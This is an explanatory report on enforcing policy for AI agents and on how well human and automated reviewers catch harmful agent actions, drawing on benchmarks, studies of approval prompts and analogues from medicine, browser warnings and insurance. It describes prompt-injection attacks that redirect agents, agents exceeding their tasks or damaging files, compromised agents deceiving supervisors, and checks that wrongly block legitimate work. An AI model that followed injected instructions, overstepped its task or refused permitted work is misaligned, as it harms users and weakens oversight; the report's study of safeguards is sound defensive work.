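Sapien returns each refusal to the agent with the check that failed, so that the agent can correct itself. Tiffany and colleagues chose this over asking the user because they think asking shifts the work of enforcement onto a person. On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, the agent made a permitted call after only 17 of 54 refusals, because most of the blocked actions were changes that the task required and the agent had no other way to make them.

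Some permitted actions may still need a person's confirmation. Whether a large transfer needs it depends on how reversible the transfer is and how much risk the user accepts, and the request alone doesn't show either. Tiffany and colleagues leave that decision to a separate confirmation policy that runs after Sapien.

Sapien also assumes the user's request is legitimate. That suits an assistant working for its owner, but the retailer's agent takes requests from strangers. If a customer asks for a $900 refund, a policy based on that request would permit it, so the retailer would still need its own fixed limits.

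### Checking the records before a change

Many business rules depend on facts already in a database, and a few lines of ordinary code can check them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such checks on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbids it. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error.

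Their checks run before any tool changes a record. Each one reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. For the retailer, a check of this kind could stop the double refund that its earlier rules missed:

```python
def check_refund(call, db):
    order = call.args["order_id"]
    if db.has_refund(order):
        return reject("This order already has a refund.")
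    return allow()
```

This version would also block a legitimate second payment after a partial refund, so the retailer would need to compare the total refunded with the price paid. The retailer also has to decide what happens if the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed to avoid blocking good actions by accident, but refusing is safer for payments.

With four checks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, completed 42.0% of its airline runs, up from 29.6%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came on tasks where a check had rejected something. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%, which matters more than the overall completion rate to a business that serves each customer once.

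Reddy and colleagues compared each rejection with the correct solution to the task and found that the checks varied greatly in quality. The cancellation check was right in all 161 of its rejections. The baggage allowance check was right in only 2 of 42, so almost everything it blocked was legitimate. A team that looked only at the overall success rate would have kept the baggage check.

In τ²-bench's retail domain, where the tools already reject many invalid requests, a similar set of checks didn't improve the success rate, which fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, and a bug in the checks explained much of it. The airline result is also limited because the researchers used the same tasks to write and test the checks, and didn't test whether a firmer written instruction would have helped as much.

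*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports smaller gains with three newer models. FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail ones. The paper also shows that the benchmark's scoring misses some policy violations. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before confirming the customer's identity, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

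### Translating a written policy into rules

Most organisations already have their policy in plain language, and a language model can turn it into code, but the quality of early translations was uneven. In one test of AgentSpec (2025), a language for writing rules for agents, the generated rules had a recall of 70.96%, so they missed nearly three in ten of the actions they should have caught.

Newer systems add checks before and after the translation. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) first looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. A model then writes the rule as a Python function and writes formal conditions that the function must satisfy. The system generates and runs tests, and then a program verifier tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. Each failure goes back to the model for another attempt.

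On a test of access to hospital databases, these rules blocked every forbidden request and no permitted one. On a test of web tasks, they blocked 99 to 100% of forbidden actions, but 5 to 9% of what they blocked was legitimate. In a third test, they stopped every attack. A model that judged each action directly against the policy did too, but agents completed more of their tasks with the generated code (63% against 40% with one of the models).

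Like Cedar's analysis, the proof cannot show that a rule matches its author's intent. A model also writes the formal conditions, so Miculicich and colleagues say a person must confirm them. Even a correct rule can receive the wrong amount or user role when it runs, because a model extracts its inputs from the agent's text.

A translation can also pass every available check and still be wrong. FORGE used a model to translate the airline policy into Datalog five times. It linked each rule to a numbered requirement, had a model describe each rule without seeing the original text, and revised the rules until their decisions all matched a model judge's on a set of recorded sessions. On three new tasks, the handwritten rules and two of the translations succeeded in all 15 runs, while the worst translation succeeded in 10.

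Seven of the eight failures had the same cause. The airline requires an approved reason for a cancellation only when the customer relies on travel insurance, but some translations also refused other cancellations for lack of a reason or a fresh confirmation. The recorded sessions contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdict each time. A test set for refund rules therefore needs valid refunds for each ground on which a customer can qualify.

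In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turn the policy into a map of the whole procedure, with steps such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and obtaining consent. Before each reply, a model locates the conversation on the map and gives the agent the next step. Across τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, the average rate at which an agent completed the same task in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. On telecom, where the order of steps matters most, it rose from 19% to 61%. Much of the gain comes from the map. On a subset of the telecom tasks, the same system reached 67.5% with the map and 35% with the plain policy text instead.

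POLICYGUIDE advises the agent and enforces very little. After each customer message, it removes the first unauthorised change the agent attempts and explains what is missing. If the agent ignores the explanation and immediately tries again, the change goes through. A $1,500 refund could fail once and then succeed, so the retailer would have to keep Rule 2 in its policy engine.

### Cases that the rules leave open

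More rules would help with some of the remaining errors in these studies, but not others. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien's policies still allowed depended on meaning, most often because the attacker's goal lay in the text of a file or message that the agent was allowed to write. An automaton can check that the agent sends one email to the right person after reading the right document, but not whether the email is honest.

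FORGE describes the same limit in a personal assistant that answers questions from its owner's manager. When the manager asks whether the owner, Alex, is free this week, a fixed rule can decide whether the manager may ask. But recognising that the reply "at the doctor's on Tuesday" reveals too much requires understanding the sentence. FORGE uses a model to make that judgement and acknowledges that a wrong one would be a breach of privacy.

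A policy may also permit actions the user didn't intend when the request is vague. If an inbox holds messages from two people named Bob and the user writes "reply to Bob", Sapien permits a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify before creating the policy, but they haven't built this. Similarly, a customer who writes "please sort this out" to the retailer's agent could want a refund, a replacement or a repair, and the rules may allow all three.

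Other actions are ones the rule writer did not foresee. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a hotel in Paris below a certain price, and an attacker told the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. FORGE's policy checked the dates and the list of known hotels but had no rule about price, so the booking went through in three runs. Someone could add a price rule now, but the engine's default will decide the next unforeseen case until someone writes a rule for it. Refusing by default will sometimes block the only way to finish a legitimate task.

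A gate can send such cases to a reviewer, but only if a rule identifies them as doubtful. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that a policy invokes, and the policy has to specify when to ask, what the reviewer sees and what the approval permits afterwards. Suppose the retailer changes the taint rule's outcome from deny to ask, so that harmless emails to couriers are no longer blocked automatically. A reviewer who sees only the text of an email may find nothing wrong with it. But the event graph records that the agent had just read an outsider's report and the internal fraud rules, and the approval request can include both facts.

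## How often people catch a bad agent action

The value of sending doubtful actions to a reviewer depends on how often the reviewer stops harmful ones. Approval logs don't record which requests were harmful, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that planted bad requests among good ones.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the share at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

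A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer approves every harmless request. In the retailer's queue, 480 of the 500 requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve 96%. The reviewer in the earlier table, who approved some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones, approved only 92%. If 3% of Claude Code's prompts were harmful, users would produce the 97% figure whether they refused exactly those prompts or refused 3% at random. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

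The comparison with plans is also imperfect. Users can reject a safe plan because it is slow, incomplete or not what they had in mind, and they see it before the work starts, when changes are easy to make. Still, the 39% suggests that many users read plans closely enough to disagree with them, so general laziness is a poor explanation for the 3%.

Frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions.

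Damage reports show two ways review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not its effect on the files. Some reports belong to both groups. The collection includes only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how often users caught a bad command in time.

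### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

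The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only six that it allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
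| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

A gate that stopped every command that either the tester or the automated reviewer objected to would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. The testers added so little partly because they were especially likely to miss the commands that the automated reviewer also missed. They rejected 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed.

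The result also depends on who has the final say. If the testers could have overruled every block, and had made the same decisions, the two together would have caught only 137 commands, or 13%. This figure illustrates the risk of letting people overrule blocks, but it isn't a forecast, because people might look harder at a command if they knew a model had already blocked it.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rejection rate stayed flat.

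### How far the result applies

Because there were so many testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points either way. A larger uncertainty is how closely the test resembled real work. The testers were not protecting their own code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so a developer with a live database might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

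Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether catching one makes a person more alert to the next. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the 89% might not hold for others. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer stopped in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company was also evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default.

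The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, because no tester faced a dangerous command both early and late. Someone who approves quickly may get through more prompts, and a task that needs 50 prompts may differ from one that needs ten. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but these differences could explain part of the decline. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise.

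Anyone with technical knowledge could in principle recognise a clearly dangerous command. Other decisions depend on what the user wants, and Wang and colleagues argue that these need a human because the necessary context may exist only in the user's head. The study didn't include such cases, or people who were trying hard. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression". In its August article, it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

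Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm. Users chose between manual approval and the automated reviewer themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

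Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted on his blog that the automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the same article's claim about resistance to prompt injection.

### Catch rates in other experiments

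Independent researchers have tested people on other tasks and found much higher catch rates. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action, taking about eight seconds per decision. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions and stopped the rest, about 60%.

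The rate varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both as overreach because the task required neither. Some participants may have welcomed the extra call, so approving an action here doesn't always mean the person wasn't paying attention.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt with a short description stopped 45% of the malicious requests. Another 20, who saw the user's original restrictions, the history of the data involved and a statement of the action's overall effect, stopped 76%. The fuller display also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and the share of legitimate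 requests refused from 8% to 14%. A low catch rate can therefore be partly due to information missing from the prompt, which would hinder even a fully attentive reviewer.

The table compares the groups in the three studies that worked with ordinary approval prompts.

| Study | People | Bad requests | Bad requests stopped | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
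| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.7% | 5.9% |

People caught the smallest share of bad requests in Anthropic's study, where such requests were rarest. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has less reason to expect a bad one than someone who has just refused three. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, in which people stop noticing a repeated prompt, to become the main danger when violations are rare. But the studies differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of a bad request, so the table does not show how much of the difference is due to rarity.

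At these rates, reviewers would stop about three, nine or 12 of the 20 harmful refunds in the retailer's queue. The retailer can't tell from published studies which number applies to its staff, but harmful requests make up 4% of its queue, a far lower share than in either of the two smaller experiments.

Yan's other two groups received fewer prompts but did not answer them more carefully. In one group, a model handled eight actions and passed ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action.

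In the third group, 35 people wrote their own rules before the simulated day. They could choose allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. This group stopped the least overreach overall, although its members rated their control about as highly as the others did. The study took about 11 minutes per person, so it cannot show whether fewer prompts would help someone who reviews all day.

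### Watching an agent work

Some products let users watch the agent and step in, instead of approving each action. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, with 22 people and 16 websites. Each site contained a dark pattern, an interface design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. They supervised by watching recorded videos, letting a video play to signal approval and skipping it to object.

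Tang and colleagues report that participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. But their table of results shows that supervision did better than working alone on only ten patterns, the same on four and worse on two. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one or two people could account for several of these differences.

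The comparison with people working alone also makes it hard to tell how much the supervisors contributed. When Operator worked alone in an earlier phase, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are a better test of the supervisor. Among them, about 80% of supervisors avoided the pre-ticked box and a confusingly worded question, but only 25% avoided an unnecessary account registration.

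Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. When asked, participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone. Supervisors also saw less of each page, and several looked only at the item the agent selected. "I did not even see other ones," one said of the alternatives. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made its choices. Supervisors paid more attention when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, and almost always checked the action first.

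An attacker can also use the agent to deceive the person supervising it. In an experiment with 303 participants, *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that many were susceptible to deception through a compromised agent. It attributes this partly to a narrow focus on the task, similar to what Tang and colleagues observed. It recommends interrupting the user with warnings and making claims easy to verify.

### How developers supervise coding agents

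*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it ran. They set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, divided it into small pieces and reviewed the code afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings may reflect one company's habits.

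These habits may also explain the gap between how often users reject plans and how often they reject commands. The developers put effort into planning because they would rather fix a design than rewrite finished code. A user who rejects a plan and then approves the commands that follow may have chosen to focus on the plan. This is risky because the agent may not follow it. Several developers still treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

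The amount of checking also depended on the work. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The second developer also found agent-written code harder to understand than their own, so even changing a font size could take a long time. Corrections required more review because the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing one.

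*Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how much a coding agent may do unsupervised. In its survey of 21 experienced users, 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven preferred to check in at major milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Whether supervising erodes the skill it needs

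Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this loss of understanding is part of a larger problem, that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good supervisor needs to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about its proposals. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, and an agent takes that practice away. As the agent improves, the supervisor intervenes less often and is less prepared for the rare case that requires it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

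Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Developers often train models on human feedback. If they count approvals as evidence of good work, a tired supervisor who approves any confident summary rewards the agent for writing confident summaries. Later versions may then produce plans that are easier to approve and harder to judge.

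For coding agents, the evidence they cite comes largely from developers' own accounts and from interviews, including a study that Passi co-wrote with Dhanorkar and others. Some of the measurements come from quite different activities. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. That doesn't show that a reviewer who approves refunds for a year catches fewer bad refunds at the end of that year than at the start.

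A sceptic can accept that tired people review badly and still doubt that supervision erodes their skill, since rest cures fatigue but doesn't restore lost expertise. The decline in Anthropic's study occurred within single sessions, so it doesn't show whether people lose skills over months. Supervisors may also improve with experience. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that knowing what the agent usually got right and wrong helped in guiding it. People learned when to trust search engines and might learn the same about agents.

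Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. The second point is stronger, because knowing one model's mistakes may be little help with its successor's. But it describes knowledge going out of date, which can happen even to a supervisor whose skills haven't declined.

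Another reply is that better tools could solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues' results give this some support, since the catch rate was much higher with a fuller display. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but argue that reviewers must still be alert when they read an explanation, and that the explanation itself can be wrong. They therefore also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. To test whether practice without AI preserves skill, the retailer could have some reviewers keep handling refund cases from start to finish while others only approve the agent's proposals, then compare the two groups' catch rates after several months.

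## What high-volume human review shows in medicine, security and public services

Doctors, radiologists, web users and insurance staff answered thousands of computer prompts long before anyone supervised an AI agent. Unlike approval logs, records in some of these fields also include later events that reveal what the reviewer missed, such as a cancer that appears a year after a clear scan.

### Drug-safety alerts

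When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software checks it against the patient's allergies and other medicines. If it finds a conflict, it shows an alert, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

Doctors override most clinical decision support alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier override rates of 49 to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020, or 92%.

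A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason physicians gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), and another 27% of the reasons were that they would adjust the dose as recommended. In roughly six out of ten overrides, the physician kept the drug but claimed to be taking the recommended precaution. Choosing a reason from a menu can become a reflex, so these answers don't prove that anyone monitored the patient.

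High override rates aren't universal either. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, describes a sample of 46,212 medication alerts, of which physicians accepted 71 to 78%, depending on the type of visit. The most frequent alerts were for excessive single doses and major drug interactions, which may have been easier to act on.

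Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, where clinicians get so many low-value alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where clinicians respond less to a particular alert the more often they see it. From January 2010 to June 2013, the 112 primary-care clinicians studied in and around New York received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

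Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the acceptance rate, so if clinicians with three reminders per visit accepted 20%, those with four would accept about 14% and those with five about 10%. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled had no detectable effect.

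The study found little sign of desensitisation. Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

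These results compare clinicians with one another, and nobody checked which overrides were correct. Clinicians who got more reminders may also have got more useless ones and been right to dismiss them. Either way, removing uninformative requests would help, though perhaps not by much. When one children's hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

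Repeated requests seem an obvious place to start reducing the number of reviews. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder had an 88% chance of overriding a repeat for the same patient, compared with 52% for those who had accepted the first one.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, lists other proposed remedies, including tiered alerts, a required justification for overriding severe ones, and software that learns from each prescriber's responses which alerts to suppress. So far, the evidence shows only that each is feasible at single sites. The last would be risky in an approval gate, because software that learns from a careless reviewer may hide the requests that the reviewer should have refused.

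Timing also affects how people respond to alerts. In the hospital interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff typically said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason.

### Browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested security specialists' earlier claim that people click through every warning. They used data on 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite the warning.

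| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six kinds of warning, users turned back more often than they continued. They ignored SSL warnings more often than malware and phishing warnings, which are almost always right. An SSL warning often means only that someone has set up a server badly.

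Chrome's click-through rate for SSL warnings was 37 percentage points higher than Firefox's, and the design surrounding the warnings may explain part of the gap. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome nine in ten, or 90%, although the person behaved identically. Chrome also blocked access completely when the problem affected certain sensitive sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out warnings that users might have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that these omissions could explain up to 15 points of the gap. They think the wording and appearance of the warnings also contributed.

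Extra clicks seem to have made little difference. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks to dismiss, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third. A retailer that adds an "Are you sure?" box to its approval screen may therefore gain very little.

Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error more often than the others (82%, compared with 57% for an expired certificate) and more quickly, which is a sign of fatigue. But in Firefox, 21% of those who opened the final confirmation box unticked the option to trust the site permanently, so at least some of them had read it.

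Earlier laboratory studies had found click-through rates of 55 to 80% for a similar Firefox warning. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said that being in the laboratory had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Participants in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands may also have behaved differently than they would in ordinary work.

### Why people miss rare targets

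People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in the laboratory by asking people to search images for a target. When they reduced the share of images containing the target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

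Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening queue. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases in the queue had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

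Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists did better in the later session, when they read 100 cases in about three hours. In that session, at least one of the six readers found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and all six found the same seven, so the signs were visible. The comparison isn't perfect, since the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

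Part of the effect comes from a change in how much evidence a person needs before raising an alarm. Suppose a hurried customer message accompanies 60% of the retailer's harmful refund requests and 10% of its harmless ones. The reviewer's queue of 500 contains 20 harmful requests, so 12 harmful and 48 harmless requests have such a message. Only 20% of the requests with the message (12 of 60) are harmful. If half the queue were harmful, the figure would be 86% (150 of 175). A reviewer who refuses only when harm is more likely than not would approve these requests in the first queue and refuse them in the second.

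That reviewer would miss 12 bad refunds a day even when fully attentive. Evans and colleagues consider the habit sensible in most of life, where claims of rare events are usually wrong. It can be harmful in screening, because missing a cancer is far worse than taking a second look.

People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* calls this a low "quitting threshold", which leaves part of the image unexamined. Attention can also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare and common targets and attribute most misses of the rare ones to mind wandering.

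The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

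### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research showing that experts make both kinds of error, and that training and explicit instructions to check the system reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

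People don't always defer, though. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which increased the number of people in detention. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These overrides were not evidence of good judgement. Similarly, a retailer that required its staff to reject 5% of refunds might just get more rejections of honest customers.

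Explanations don't reliably help either. Green cites experiments in which an explanation made people trust an algorithm's advice more even when the advice was wrong. The catch rate was higher under Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompt, but that prompt gave the reviewer facts about the action, while an explanation of a recommendation mainly gives reasons to accept it. A refund reviewer probably needs the order record more than the agent's reasons.

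### Review in name only at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna's claims system, PXDX, flagged any test or treatment that didn't match the company's list for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, according to former employees whose accounts Consumer Action (2023) summarises.

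Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." Another excerpt, in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*, describes one medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in a month. That would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but 1,000 hours at one minute per claim, which is more than the roughly 730 hours in a month.

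More alert doctors would still not have made this a real review, because the system let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. They could not have noticed a reason to pay that wasn't already in the software's data. Appeals were also a weak check. The claims typically involved a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew many patients would pay rather than contest a denial.

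Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. That is a reasonable use of automation, but the criticism was about the claims that doctors refused. A former official who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that the team had worried about a legal grey area and that Cigna's lawyers had cleared the idea.

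Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it used PXDX to deny payments it owed under its policies and that the lack of any requirement to open medical records violated California competition law. Crooks and Liars (2023) reports that one plaintiff's doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and that another's had ordered a test for vitamin D deficiency.

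### Matching the remedy to the cause

The alerts, scans, police matches and insurance claims point to four reasons a reviewer can fail. The table applies them to the retailer's refund queue.

| Cause | What the retailer might see | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Fresh, unhurried reviewers miss bad refunds that they catch when bad ones are common | Remove harmless requests from the queue; give short bursts of known cases with feedback |
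| Fatigue | The catch rate falls during a shift and recovers after a break | Fewer repeated requests, shorter shifts |
| Automation bias | Reviewers approve bad refunds that they would refuse if they saw the case without the agent's recommendation | Have reviewers record a decision before they see the recommendation |
| No time or authority | Decisions take less time than reading the case would, or reviewers cannot refuse | More staff, access to the records, power to refuse |

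Reviewers may miss harmful requests for more than one reason, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A break can reduce fatigue, for example, but bad refunds will still be rare, and a reviewer who has only 1.2 seconds to decide won't benefit from feedback. Filtering out harmless requests before review makes harmful ones less rare and reviewers less tired, but it works only if the software rarely filters out a harmful request.

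### Directing radiologists' attention in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested the use of AI risk scores to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial randomly assigned women either to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the trial included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74, and that the AI scored the mammograms of about half of them from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University, whose researcher Kristina Lång led the team.

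The researchers could measure misses because some women later developed symptoms or had further tests. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines an "interval cancer" as a primary breast cancer that screening didn't detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

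Earlier analyses found that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives, according to ecancer. The final results, published in January 2026, also showed 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI-supported group. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was significantly higher with AI support than the 73.8% achieved by standard reading, according to epocrates. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so 1.5% of women without cancer got a false alarm in each.

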